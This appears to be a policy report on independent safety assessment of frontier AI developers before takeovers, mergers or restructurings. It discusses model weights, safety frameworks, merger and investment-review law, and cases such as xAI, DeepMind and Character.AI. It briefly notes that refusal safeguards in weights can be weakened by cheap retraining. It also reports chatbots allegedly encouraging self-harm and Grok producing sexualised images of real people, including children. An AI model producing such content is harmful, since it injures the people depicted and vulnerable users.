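# Independent safety assessment of frontier AI developers before a takeover, merger or restructuring

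## What changes hands when a frontier AI developer is sold or restructured

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. It can come under new control through a sale, a merger, a change in its voting rights or a bankruptcy. In an independent safety assessment, a regulator or an outside assessor with no stake in the deal would examine the developer's models, safeguards, security, incidents, staff and promises before closing, when the deal takes legal effect. No law appears to require exactly this, and no one seems to have published a detailed proposal for it.

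Four completed, pending or possible deals in 2026 make this a practical question. Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses, signed an agreement on 16 September to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha (Deutscher, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, 2026). By November the merger was in its final stages (BetaKit, *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*, 2026). The chipmaker AMD closed its all-stock purchase of World Labs, whose models generate three-dimensional scenes, on 13 November. ABC Money's *AMD Closes $8.2bn World Labs Deal, Hires Fei-Fei Li* (2026) put the price at roughly $8.2 billion. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, which is a platform for sharing models rather than a frontier developer, for $12.93 billion. That deal will probably close in the first half of 2027 if regulators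 approve it, according to Shivam's *AI in 2026* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and Tesla have each named directors to negotiate a possible merger (Singh, *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*), but they had announced no terms as of late November.

Governments have taken an interest in these deals, mostly for reasons other than AI safety. The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia would gain control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Germany plans to take a stake in Cohere for a symbolic €1, with extensive special rights attached. The guarantees that its Digital Ministry named in NewsBreak's *Germany investing symbolic €1 stake in Canadian AI firm Cohere* concern digital sovereignty, competitiveness, jobs,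 research and investment. For SpaceX and Tesla, Singh lists SpaceX's defence contracts and Tesla's dependence on China as the regulatory obstacles. Press reports rarely give the full scope of an official inquiry, so safety questions may be coming up in private.

### Weights, checkpoints and safeguards

Training an AI model produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Copying the file leaves the original unchanged, so a sale contract settles who owns the weights but not, by itself, who has them.

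Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at various points in training. A company with a single product on the market may hold dozens of them. Some may date from before the company trained the model to decline dangerous requests. Others may be more capable than anything it has released and have yet to be tested. A buyer gets these too, although customers and outside researchers may never have seen them.

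Some safeguards are built into the weights by training the model further on examples of requests it should decline, until it usually refuses such requests. Any copy of the weights includes these safeguards, but anyone who has a copy can weaken them with a little more training, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Other safeguards run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. These include filters that screen requests and answers, checks on who the customers are, and monitoring of accounts. Staff have to tune them and respond to the alarms.

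Anthropic's 2026 releases illustrate how much can depend on a developer's decisions about access. In April the company restricted access to its Claude Mythos model after internal tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that on 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with extra safeguards against certain cyber, biological and chemical uses, while Mythos remained limited to selected partners. Managers decided to restrict access to Mythos, and other managers could reverse that decision because nothing in the weights file enforces it.

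Most of the large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out how they plan to make such decisions, including which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered the twelve frameworks in print in December 2025. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and calls for tighter security for the weights and stricter limits on use when a model reaches them. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

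All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for their own revision. This is probably the comparison's most important finding for a change of control, because a new owner who dislikes a framework can rewrite it instead of breaking it. Legislation only partly limits this. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but in the passage METR quotes, the thresholds are those the developer itself uses.

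Some companies involved in deals have also committed to less than others, so an assessor would have to start by establishing which commitments could be lost. Cohere, Nvidia and xAI are on METR's list, but Aleph Alpha, AMD, World Labs, Hugging Face and Tesla are not. METR found no capability thresholds or halting conditions in Cohere's framework. In xAI's, it found conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development.

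### The forms a deal can take

The legal form of a deal largely determines where the model weights, staff and safety commitments end up. Details vary by country, but the general pattern is fairly consistent.

In a share purchase, the buyer acquires the company's shares from their holders, and the company remains the same legal entity. It still owns its model weights, employs its staff and publishes its framework. The buyer gains the power to elect the board, which can replace the managers and revise the framework. Staff who held shares or options may make enough money from the sale to afford to leave.

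In an asset purchase, the company stays with its old owners and the buyer chooses which assets to take, which might be only the weights of one model. The seller can keep a copy unless the contract obliges it to delete its files, and deletion is hard to prove. In the United States the buyer has to offer jobs to the people it wants, while in Britain and the European Union employment contracts generally pass to the buyer along with a business. The seller's voluntary safety framework doesn't bind the buyer unless the buyer agrees to adopt it, and the seller may no longer have a model to apply it to.

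A merger combines two companies, and the surviving one holds the assets, contracts and debts of both. One board then controls two sets of weights and has to decide which safety rules apply to them. That board may be largely one company's, even if the deal is called a merger. Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* described the deal as effectively an acquisition by Cohere.

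In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer hires a company's key people and pays to license its technology without acquiring the company. If the licence covers the model weights, both organisations then hold them. The original developer keeps ownership of the technology, its copy of the weights and its published commitments, but it loses the people who carried out those commitments, and they now work under whatever policy their new employer has. The form of a deal can stay undecided until late in the talks. IBTimes Australia's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal* (2026) reports that the two companies' committees could also settle on licensing, a joint venture or supply agreements.

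Control can also move without an outside buyer. A recapitalisation changes who holds which ownership and voting rights, as OpenAI's did in 2025. It leaves the weights, staff and commitments in place, but different people may then have the power to enforce or change those commitments. Such a change can strengthen oversight. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that, at the close of its Series C funding round, the company amended its charter to create a class of stock held only by an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic.

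That trust is now part of a listed company, Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in its listing on 19 November 2026. In a public listing, a company sells shares on a stock exchange, usually to many investors at once, and whether control moves depends on the voting rights of each class of share. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, NPR reported, and the founders effectively control the other three seats. The seven co-founders also hold 50.1% of the votes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

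The listing gave outsiders a stake in the company but not control of it. The weak point is that all seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Judging by the numbers alone, the founders might supply that majority themselves. In an NPR interview, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described a slightly different danger, that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over, for example, whether to delay a model for more tests. He also expects investors to press the company when a safety decision hurts the share price. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems' safety and would not bend to business or political pressure.

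An insolvency sale happens when the developer can no longer pay its debts. Whoever runs the sale, often a trustee or administrator, has to raise money for the creditors, and the model weights may be among the few valuable assets left. Many of the staff may already have left. The buyer generally takes the assets free of most of the old company's obligations, and a voluntary safety policy created little obligation even before the sale.

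### Two questions in one word

"Assessing" a developer before a deal can mean either assessing its safety or valuing it. A safety assessment examines what the developer's models can do, how well its safeguards and security work, what has gone wrong, and whether it still has the people and rules to deal with the next problem. It produces a set of findings, each with some degree of assurance, meaning the confidence that the assessor's work justifies. A valuation estimates the monetary value of the company or its assets, based on stated assumptions and usually for a party with an interest in the deal.

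A developer's sale price is a poor guide to its safety, and the figures for World Labs don't show what its models could do in the wrong hands. World Labs was in funding talks at a valuation of around $5 billion in January 2026 and then sold to AMD for roughly $8.2 billion. ABC Money read the rise as a sign of how hard chipmakers are bidding for research talent as much as of World Labs' commercial progress. The sale figure is also approximate. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) calculates that the shares AMD issued at closing were worth nearer $8.0 billion at that day's price.

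A valuation and a safety assessment need some of the same facts, such as a full list of checkpoints and a record of who holds copies. Theft of the weights matters to both, since it ends the owner's exclusive use and puts the model beyond its safeguards. But some things that raise the valuation can also increase the risk. The ability to find unknown flaws in software is valuable to a security company and is also a reason to restrict a model. Filters and monitoring cost money, so a valuer who assumes the buyer will cut them may arrive at a higher figure.

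### One closing, step by step

Larkfield, an invented developer, has one released model, which customers reach through Larkfield's own servers and filters. It also has an unreleased checkpoint of its next model, saved before any refusal training. In early tests, the checkpoint came close to the framework's threshold for help with cyberattacks. A safety team of 25 is halfway through the full set of tests. A large cloud company buys all of Larkfield's shares.

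On the morning of the closing, an assessor computes a hash of each weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes. She computes the hashes again a month later, and they all match.

In that month, nine of the 25 resigned, including the two who designed the cyber tests. The buyer connected Larkfield's network to its own, and the number of people who can reach the unreleased checkpoint rose from 40 to 900. It also began offering the released model through its own cloud service, where requests don't pass through Larkfield's filters. The buyer's head of product now decides whether to release the next model, and has promised it to customers by spring. The new board used the framework's revision clause to leave the halting condition to management's judgement. Larkfield's safety position is worse as a result, but comparing the files would not have shown this.

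A different cloud company could have made Larkfield safer by bringing better security than a start-up could afford, keeping the filters in place and doubling the safety team. The fingerprints would still have matched. To tell the two buyers apart before closing, an assessor would need to know the buyer's plans for access, staffing and release decisions, and its record of keeping such promises.

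## What happened to safety commitments in earlier deals

The case for assessing a developer before a deal rests partly on the claim that developers have handled safety differently after someone else took control of them. Most of the evidence comes from DeepMind, Inflection, Character.AI and xAI, which together went through six changes of ownership, staff or legal status between 2014 and 2026. xAI is the only one whose safety practice was graded by a similar method before and after a deal.

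| Date | Event | Form | Safety commitment beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Share purchase | Promise of an ethics board and no military use |
| March 2024 | Microsoft hires most of Inflection's staff | Licence-and-hire deal | Voluntary commitments to the White House |
| May 2024 | xAI gives up benefit-corporation status | Charter amendment, no sale | Legal duty to weigh a public purpose |
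| August 2024 | Google hires Character.AI's founders | Licence-and-hire deal | Content rules, but no published safety framework |
| March 2025 | xAI merges with X | All-stock merger | Draft safety framework |
| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | All-stock purchase | Final safety framework |

There is no public record of an outside body examining safety before any of these events took effect. Competition authorities looked into the two licence-and-hire deals only after the staff had moved.

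### DeepMind's ethics board

Press accounts agree that when Google bought DeepMind, a London research laboratory, the founders required Google to create an ethics board to oversee the use of the technology and to keep the technology out of military work. In 2019 the magazine 1843 reported that the two sides had signed an agreement giving the board control over any general, human-level AI that DeepMind might build. Google never published the board's membership or decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether the board ever blocked anything.

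DeepMind's founders apparently didn't think these terms were enough. For several years they negotiated for a legal structure that would make the company more independent, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that a council of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. By then Google had owned DeepMind for seven years, and the founders' main leverage was probably the threat to leave.

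The best-documented loss of a safety commitment concerned patient data. DeepMind's health division worked with British hospitals, and in 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of outside reviewers, who published annual reports on the division. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind its main hospital app would move to Google, and the panel closed. This reorganisation within one corporate group, with no outside buyer, ended the only oversight of DeepMind whose findings the public could read.

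The condition on military work lasted longer. Google's published AI principles ruled out weapons from 2018 until the company removed that passage in February 2025. This change came eleven years after the 2014 sale, so it is hard to attribute to the sale. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta alongside Google DeepMind among the companies that reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, so an independent DeepMind might well have done the same.

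DeepMind is also the best candidate for a developer that a larger owner made safer. Google DeepMind, as the merged laboratory is now called, came third of nine companies in the 2026 index, with a C. Reviewers praised its safety framework for tying each level of danger to a level of security for the weights, on a scale developed by the research institute RAND. The index also lists a fund that pays $5 million to $15 million a year for outside safety research, which few start-ups could afford. But these measures can't be compared with DeepMind's practice before the takeover, because in 2013 it had no models that needed such protection. The Future of Life Institute also found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The founders had wanted the ethics board to have a similar role.

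### Inflection and Character.AI

Inflection trained its own large models and used them in a chatbot called Pi. In July 2023 it was one of the first seven companies to make voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of new models and protection of unreleased weights. Eight months later Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and licensed its models.

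*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores the 16 companies that eventually signed. It uses only what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024, nine months after the Microsoft deal. Inflection met 11 of the 30 indicators, Microsoft 22 and Google 23. On the security of model weights, Inflection scored zero and Microsoft 66.7%.

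Those figures suggest that Inflection's former staff joined a company with better security, or at least one that discloses more about it. The zero is weak evidence, though, because ten other signatories also scored zero and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures private. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so they can't show whether Inflection's record worsened after the deal or was already poor.

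Their method also relied on published documents, so it would not have revealed whether those documents had become inaccurate after a deal in which staff left. Inflection and Google were the only companies to earn the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who handle misuse and harmful content. Inflection earned it for documents describing how the team reviewed models before launch, although most of the company's employees had left by the scoring date. Those descriptions may still have been accurate.

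The 2023 commitments could also stop applying without anyone breaking them. For the first seven signatories, they covered models more powerful than the industry frontier of the time. Inflection's new chief executive said in late 2024 that the company had stopped competing to build next-generation models, so most of the commitments had nothing left to apply to. In May 2024, two months after the deal, Inflection and other developers had also pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Inflection is not among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared in December 2025.

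Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters or real people, and many of its users were teenagers. In August 2024 Google hired its two founders and some of its researchers, and licensed its models non-exclusively. Two months later Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, the founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the chatbots heavily. Other families also sued, alleging that the chatbots had encouraged self-harm or held sexual conversations with minors. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle several of the cases before a jury had decided who was responsible.

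Garcia's son died in February 2024, six months before the deal, so the deal can't have caused his death. Character.AI's protections for minors became stricter after the deal. In October 2024 the company announced that it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy over the previous six months, a period that began before the deal. It introduced a separate model for teenagers that December and barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. Lawsuits and pressure from regulators are a better explanation for these steps than the deal, since Google did not take over the company.

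The harms linked to Character.AI still counted against Google in safety grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) advised Google DeepMind to consider distancing itself from Character.AI, and reviewers for the 2026 edition cited the lawsuits when they graded Google DeepMind on current harms. A buyer in a licence-and-hire deal can therefore take some of the blame for a product without gaining the power to fix it.

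### xAI under one controller

Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada in March 2023 and a month later became a benefit corporation, which is similar to a public benefit corporation. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's public impact every year and the company to publish a report. That would have been the closest any of these cases came to an ongoing independent assessment. The requirement was probably weaker than reported, because benefit-corporation laws usually let a company assess itself against an outside standard.

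xAI's status as a benefit corporation lasted 13 months. Nevada's records show that the company gave it up in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A year later, xAI was still telling a court that it was a benefit corporation, the Future of Life Institute noted. No sale took place, so a rule requiring an assessment only when a company changes hands would not have applied.

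Musk controlled both xAI and the social network X when they merged in March 2025. X users had been able to use Grok, xAI's chatbot, since November 2023. The month before the merger, xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months, but it missed that deadline and published in August. Its grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index rose from D- in December 2024 to D in July 2025. Any effect the merger had on xAI's safety practices is too small to see in this record.

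SpaceX confirmed its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, filed for its stock-market listing, states that Musk elects a majority of the board through his own class of shares, and the remaining directors as long as he holds most of the combined votes. The purchase therefore left Musk in ultimate control of xAI, though it changed who managed some of the staff. In June 2026 an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink satellite service took over the team of several hundred experts who help train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

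### The two gradings of xAI

SpaceX's purchase of xAI, like xAI's merger with X, fell between two editions of the index, for which a panel of outside experts graded companies in six domains. The December 2025 edition used evidence up to 8 November 2025, and the summer 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Between the two editions, xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 on a scale of 0 to 4.3, its grade fell from D to F, and its rank fell from fourth of eight companies to seventh of nine.

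| Domain | December 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- |
| Current harms | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C | D |

If the letter grades are converted back into points, about three-quarters of the fall comes from the last two domains, which both depend heavily on what a company chooses to disclose. The Institute sends each company a survey, and in 2026 xAI did not answer it for the first time since the index began. One information-sharing indicator records whether a company answered, and 16 of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing, which counts towards governance. Meta skipped the survey in 2025 but answered it in 2026, and it was the only company whose score rose.

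xAI's refusal to answer the survey is a real change in behaviour, and it came after the purchase, since the Institute sent the survey out in April. But it is weak evidence about whether xAI tested its models less. The fall in the governance grade is also poor evidence of the deal's effects, because some of it may reflect the graders' opinion of the deal itself. One of the grade's indicators covers a company's legal structure, and the graders' evidence sheet for xAI listed the SpaceX purchase under that indicator.

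Other changes in method probably mattered less. The 2026 edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, but both belong to the current-harms domain, where xAI already had an F. Two of the panel's eight members left and one joined. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the new member graded more harshly than the others.

Timing is a more serious difficulty, because the purchase came 86 days into the 207 days between the two evidence dates. In the weeks before it, around the turn of the year, users of X used Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people, some of them children. The 2026 reviewers cited this episode, which the 2025 reviewers could not have known about. The models also changed, and the Institute notes that Grok 4.1 came out too late for its December edition. Reviewers in both editions complained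 that xAI's framework did not set out what the company would do when a model crossed a threshold.

Companies that had no deal provide a rough check on whether the purchase caused xAI's fall. The score of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fell slightly further, from 1.02 to 0.47, and the index records no change of ownership there. The panel graded eight companies in both editions, and only xAI and DeepSeek fell by more than half a point. If ownership made no difference and the company sold had been picked at random from the eight, there would have been a one in four chance that it fell at least as far as xAI did, which is far too high to attribute the fall to the purchase.

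### Staff and disclosure at xAI

Evidence from staff is more detailed than the grades but no easier to date. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) counted two co-founders and at least six other researchers who had left within a few weeks. One of the co-founders, Jimmy Ba, led research and safety and announced his departure eight days after SpaceX confirmed the purchase. The clearest sign that the deal itself helped people to leave is The Decoder's report, in *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, that several of them used money from the merger to start companies.

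Musk instead said that some people had to go in a restructuring meant to speed up the company's work. In March he posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reported that an investor group later complained that SpaceX's listing documents left out this post. Rebuilding on that scale would disrupt safety work under any owner.

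Former employees also describe problems that started before the purchase. One told The Verge anonymously that there was no safety at all in the company, according to The Decoder. People leaving in early February were mostly describing the company under its previous owner. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer, is suing over his dismissal, which he blames on his safety warnings. He left in September 2025, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). If his allegations are true, SpaceX bought a company that already had a weak safety culture. An assessor could have reported this before the deal closed, but it would not show that the purchase made safety worse.

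xAI's new owner, SpaceX, did disclose more about some risks. US securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to warn investors of serious risks, a duty xAI did not have as a private company. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that xAI could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive imagery, The Jerusalem Post reported. The company also listed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as a risk, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*, while continuing to offer them. These warnings covered risks to investors' money, which overlap only partly with risks of harm to other people.

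Later evidence is mixed. In September 2026, SpaceX released Grok 4.7 with what Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, called safety upgrades. The release came too late for the summer grades, and a company's launch claims are much weaker evidence than an outside test. On 1 December, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported that the state had sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that staff warnings had gone unheeded. No court has ruled on those claims.

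### Reasoning from six events

A single case can show one way a promise fails. DeepMind's health panel disappeared when its division moved, and Inflection's commitments remained in place after the work they were meant to govern had ended. An assessor could look for either weakness in the next deal. Six events can't show how often such failures happen, or whether they are more common after a deal than without one.

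Developers also weaken safety commitments without a change of ownership. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and Meta had both weakened earlier pledges to pause when their models neared a dangerous threshold. A fair test of whether deals weaken commitments would compare developers that changed hands with similar ones that didn't over the same months. Even that comparison could mislead, because companies don't change hands at random. A developer that is running out of money may cut its safety team and look for a buyer at the same time, and the sale would then appear to have caused the cuts.

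New management can also improve safety. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's own AI work. Meta's safety score then rose from 1.10 to 1.32 between the two editions of the index, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk after the leadership reshuffle. The score probably rose partly because Meta decided to answer the survey. But Meta changed its testing as well as its disclosure, giving outside evaluators access to versions of its Muse Spark model before release.

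Improvements of this kind are probably under-reported. Lawsuits and angry former employees expose failures, while a buyer that spends heavily on protecting model weights has reason to keep that quiet. The Future of Life Institute leaves spending on weight security out of its grades because companies rarely disclose it. A large owner can most plausibly help a small developer by improving its security, so the public record may make takeovers look worse for safety than they are.

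## Which existing reviews reach such a deal

Buying a frontier developer can require clearance from several authorities before closing, but none of them is responsible for examining AI safety. Competition authorities examine the deal's effect on prices, quality and innovation, while investment-screening bodies examine national security, in most countries only when the buyer is foreign. AI safety laws impose duties on developers regardless of who owns them, but none appears to let a regulator delay a sale. Britain's National Security and Investment Act comes closest to a safety review because it can apply to domestic buyers and to sales of model weights alone, though ministers would still have to find a risk to national security.

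### Merger control in the United States

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR) requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before they close a large acquisition, which in 2026 generally means one worth at least about $134 million. AMD paid about 60 times that for World Labs. After notifying, the companies must wait 30 days. If either agency has concerns, it can issue a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after both sides have complied. That often takes most of a year.

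The companies file the agreement, their revenues by industry, and any studies their directors or officers used to judge the deal's effect on competition. The form does not cover model evaluations, the security of weights or safety staff. In early 2025 the FTC introduced a longer form that required more documents and a description of where the two businesses compete or supply each other. A federal court in Texas vacated it on 12 February 2026, and by March the authorities were accepting the old form again, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings. The FTC considers the old form inadequate and may write a new rule.

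The ruling made little difference to safety assessors, since the longer form had no safety questions either, but it does make adding them harder. The court held that the FTC had exceeded its authority and had not adequately justified the new requirements, even though they concerned competition. Questions about dangerous capabilities would be further from the statute's purpose, so adding them would probably require an act of Congress.

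The legal test comes from section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The authorities can let the waiting period expire, negotiate conditions or go to court, but they can't block a deal on their own. Safety can count only as an aspect of quality. For example, a merger could weaken competition between two developers that were making their models safer to win cautious customers. The sale of a careful developer to a careless buyer from another industry would not raise this issue.

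Judges have also been unwilling to weigh public safety against competition. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, and the Court held that antitrust law did not allow this defense. The case arose under a different statute, the Sherman Act, but it suggests how a court might treat a merger challenge based on AI safety.

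Some changes of control need no HSR filing. A person who already holds at least half the votes in two companies can usually combine them without one. An investor can buy up to 10% of a company's voting shares without filing if it intends to stay passive. Licence-and-hire deals often need no filing either. According to Mondaq, the filing duty covers purchases of voting securities, assets and interests in unincorporated businesses, and a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers is none of these.

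In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was examining whether companies had structured such deals to avoid filing. In February, a group of senators asked both authorities to investigate specific cases. Much of the debate concerns Nvidia's $20 billion arrangement with the chip start-up Groq, in which Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leaders. The authorities can challenge a deal under the Clayton Act even if it needed no filing, but they have to find out about it themselves, possibly after the staff have moved.

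The FTC's power over deceptive business practices may be more useful for enforcing safety promises than its merger powers. When Facebook was buying WhatsApp in 2014, an FTC official wrote to both companies that WhatsApp had to keep honouring its privacy promises after the sale. The agency could treat a developer's published safety framework the same way, but it would have difficulty holding a new owner to the original promises because these frameworks allow developers to revise them.

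### Microsoft, OpenAI and the British test

In Britain companies can choose whether to notify a merger, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review one that they haven't notified. It has jurisdiction if the target's British turnover exceeds £100 million, or if the merging companies together supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the country and the deal adds to that share. A further test covers some purchases by very large companies. The CMA assesses whether the merger would substantially lessen competition. The first phase takes up to 40 working days and the second up to 24 weeks, which can be extended by eight. The CMA can clear the deal, accept commitments or, unlike its American counterparts, prohibit the deal on its own authority.

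The CMA took from December 2023 to March 2025 to conclude that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. British law recognises three levels of control over a company: material influence over its policy, de facto control of that policy, and a controlling interest. A move to a higher level counts as a new merger. The CMA found that Microsoft had acquired material influence in 2019 and had not since gained de facto control.

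Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, traces the strong finding of influence to Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment, its informal access to OpenAI's governance, its exclusive supply of computing power and its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's declining dependence on Microsoft counted against a finding of control. OpenAI had found new investors and a bank credit facility, and Microsoft had given up exclusive supply in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could build data centres with other partners.

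The CMA found no merger, so it never applied the competition test. A partner with that much influence could press a developer to release a model early without coming under review. The relationship also kept changing after the decision. In the October 2025 recapitalisation, Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27% and gave up its right of first refusal.

Other authorities have mostly reached similar conclusions. Vaithyanathan counts eight transactions between leading AI laboratories and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023, and nearly all fell outside merger law. A licence-and-hire deal can still qualify as a merger, as Microsoft's deal with Inflection did in the UK. The CMA cleared that deal on the merits, while Brazil ordered a review under a discretionary power over deals below its revenue thresholds. Vaithyanathan also sees a drawback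 in a broader test, which would catch a good deal of ordinary investment.

### Could a British minister intervene on safety?

The Enterprise Act 2002 lets British ministers intervene in some mergers for reasons other than competition. The permitted grounds are media plurality, the stability of the financial system and the capacity to deal with public health emergencies, but not AI safety. The health ground is a poor substitute because it concerns the country's capacity to respond to an emergency, and a model that could help to cause an emergency would seldom affect that capacity.

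A minister could, however, add AI safety to the list of permitted grounds for intervention, even while a deal is under way. In September 2008 the government intervened in Lloyds' takeover of the bank HBOS to protect financial stability, which was not yet on the list, and Parliament approved the addition the following month. Under this procedure the CMA reports on the merger and the minister decides whether the public interest justifies blocking it, allowing it or attaching conditions. The CMA has no expertise in testing dangerous capabilities, but the government could ask its AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models, to help.

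This is probably the quickest way for Britain to get a safety review without passing a new act, but it has two weaknesses. The minister has to be willing to intervene, and would probably do so only after someone had raised concerns about a particular deal. The deal also has to be a merger in the legal sense, so the review would still not cover a partnership like Microsoft's with OpenAI.

### Foreign investment

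The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review some minority stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can review such a stake if the investor gains a board seat, non-public technical information or a say in important decisions.

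Most filings are voluntary, but CFIUS can open a case itself, and the President can order a buyer to sell even after closing. A filing describes the parties, their owners, the target's products and the foreign buyer's plans. The committee has 45 days for a review and normally another 45 for an investigation, and the President then has 15 days to decide. Filing is compulsory for certain deals, including many that involve technology that would need a licence for export to the buyer's country. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models in that category, but in May it said it would not enforce the rule.

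CFIUS analyses risk in three parts. Threat is the foreign buyer's intention and ability to harm national security, vulnerability is the weaknesses in the American business that the buyer could exploit, and consequence is the damage if it did. If Larkfield, the invented developer from the first section, had a foreign buyer, the committee would ask whether the buyer or its government might use the unreleased checkpoint for cyberattacks, how easily ownership would give them access to it, and how much harm the model could do.

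Answering the last question requires the same tests of dangerous capabilities that a safety assessor would want. But the definition of threat excludes the most ordinary safety problem, a well-meaning owner who cuts the safety team or removes the filters. A company from a close ally would probably pass however careless it was, and CFIUS would have no jurisdiction if Larkfield's buyer were American.

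When CFIUS does find a risk, it has stronger powers than most regulators. It can clear a deal on condition that the buyer limits access to certain technology, appoints an approved security officer or pays for an outside monitor. Such conditions could require a new owner to keep a developer's weights secure and to accept independent checks afterwards. CFIUS keeps most of its work confidential, so outsiders might not learn about the conditions.

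### Germany and the European Union

In the European Union, the member state receiving a foreign investment decides whether to allow it, based on security or public order. The EU's 2019 screening regulation lists artificial intelligence among the technologies member states may consider, and lets other member states and the European Commission comment, usually within 35 days. In December 2025, negotiators agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen investments in a minimum list of sectors, including AI.

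Germany's rules come unusually close to a test of dangerous capabilities. A buyer from outside the EU must notify the government before it acquires 20% or more of a company whose self-optimising AI systems could be used to carry out cyberattacks, impersonate people for disinformation or conduct surveillance. Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha might fall under this rule, depending on what Aleph Alpha's systems can do. The capability would only trigger the review, and officials would then decide the case on grounds of security or public order.

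### Britain's national security law

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 has a much wider reach. A buyer must get approval before it acquires more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that does certain sensitive work, and a deal that closes without it is void. AI is one of the sensitive areas, though the government's original definition covered only AI used to identify or track people, objects or events, or used for advanced robotics or cybersecurity. Ministers can also "call in" an acquisition outside the compulsory areas if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security. They can do this for up to five years after closing, even if the buyer acquires only material influence over the company.

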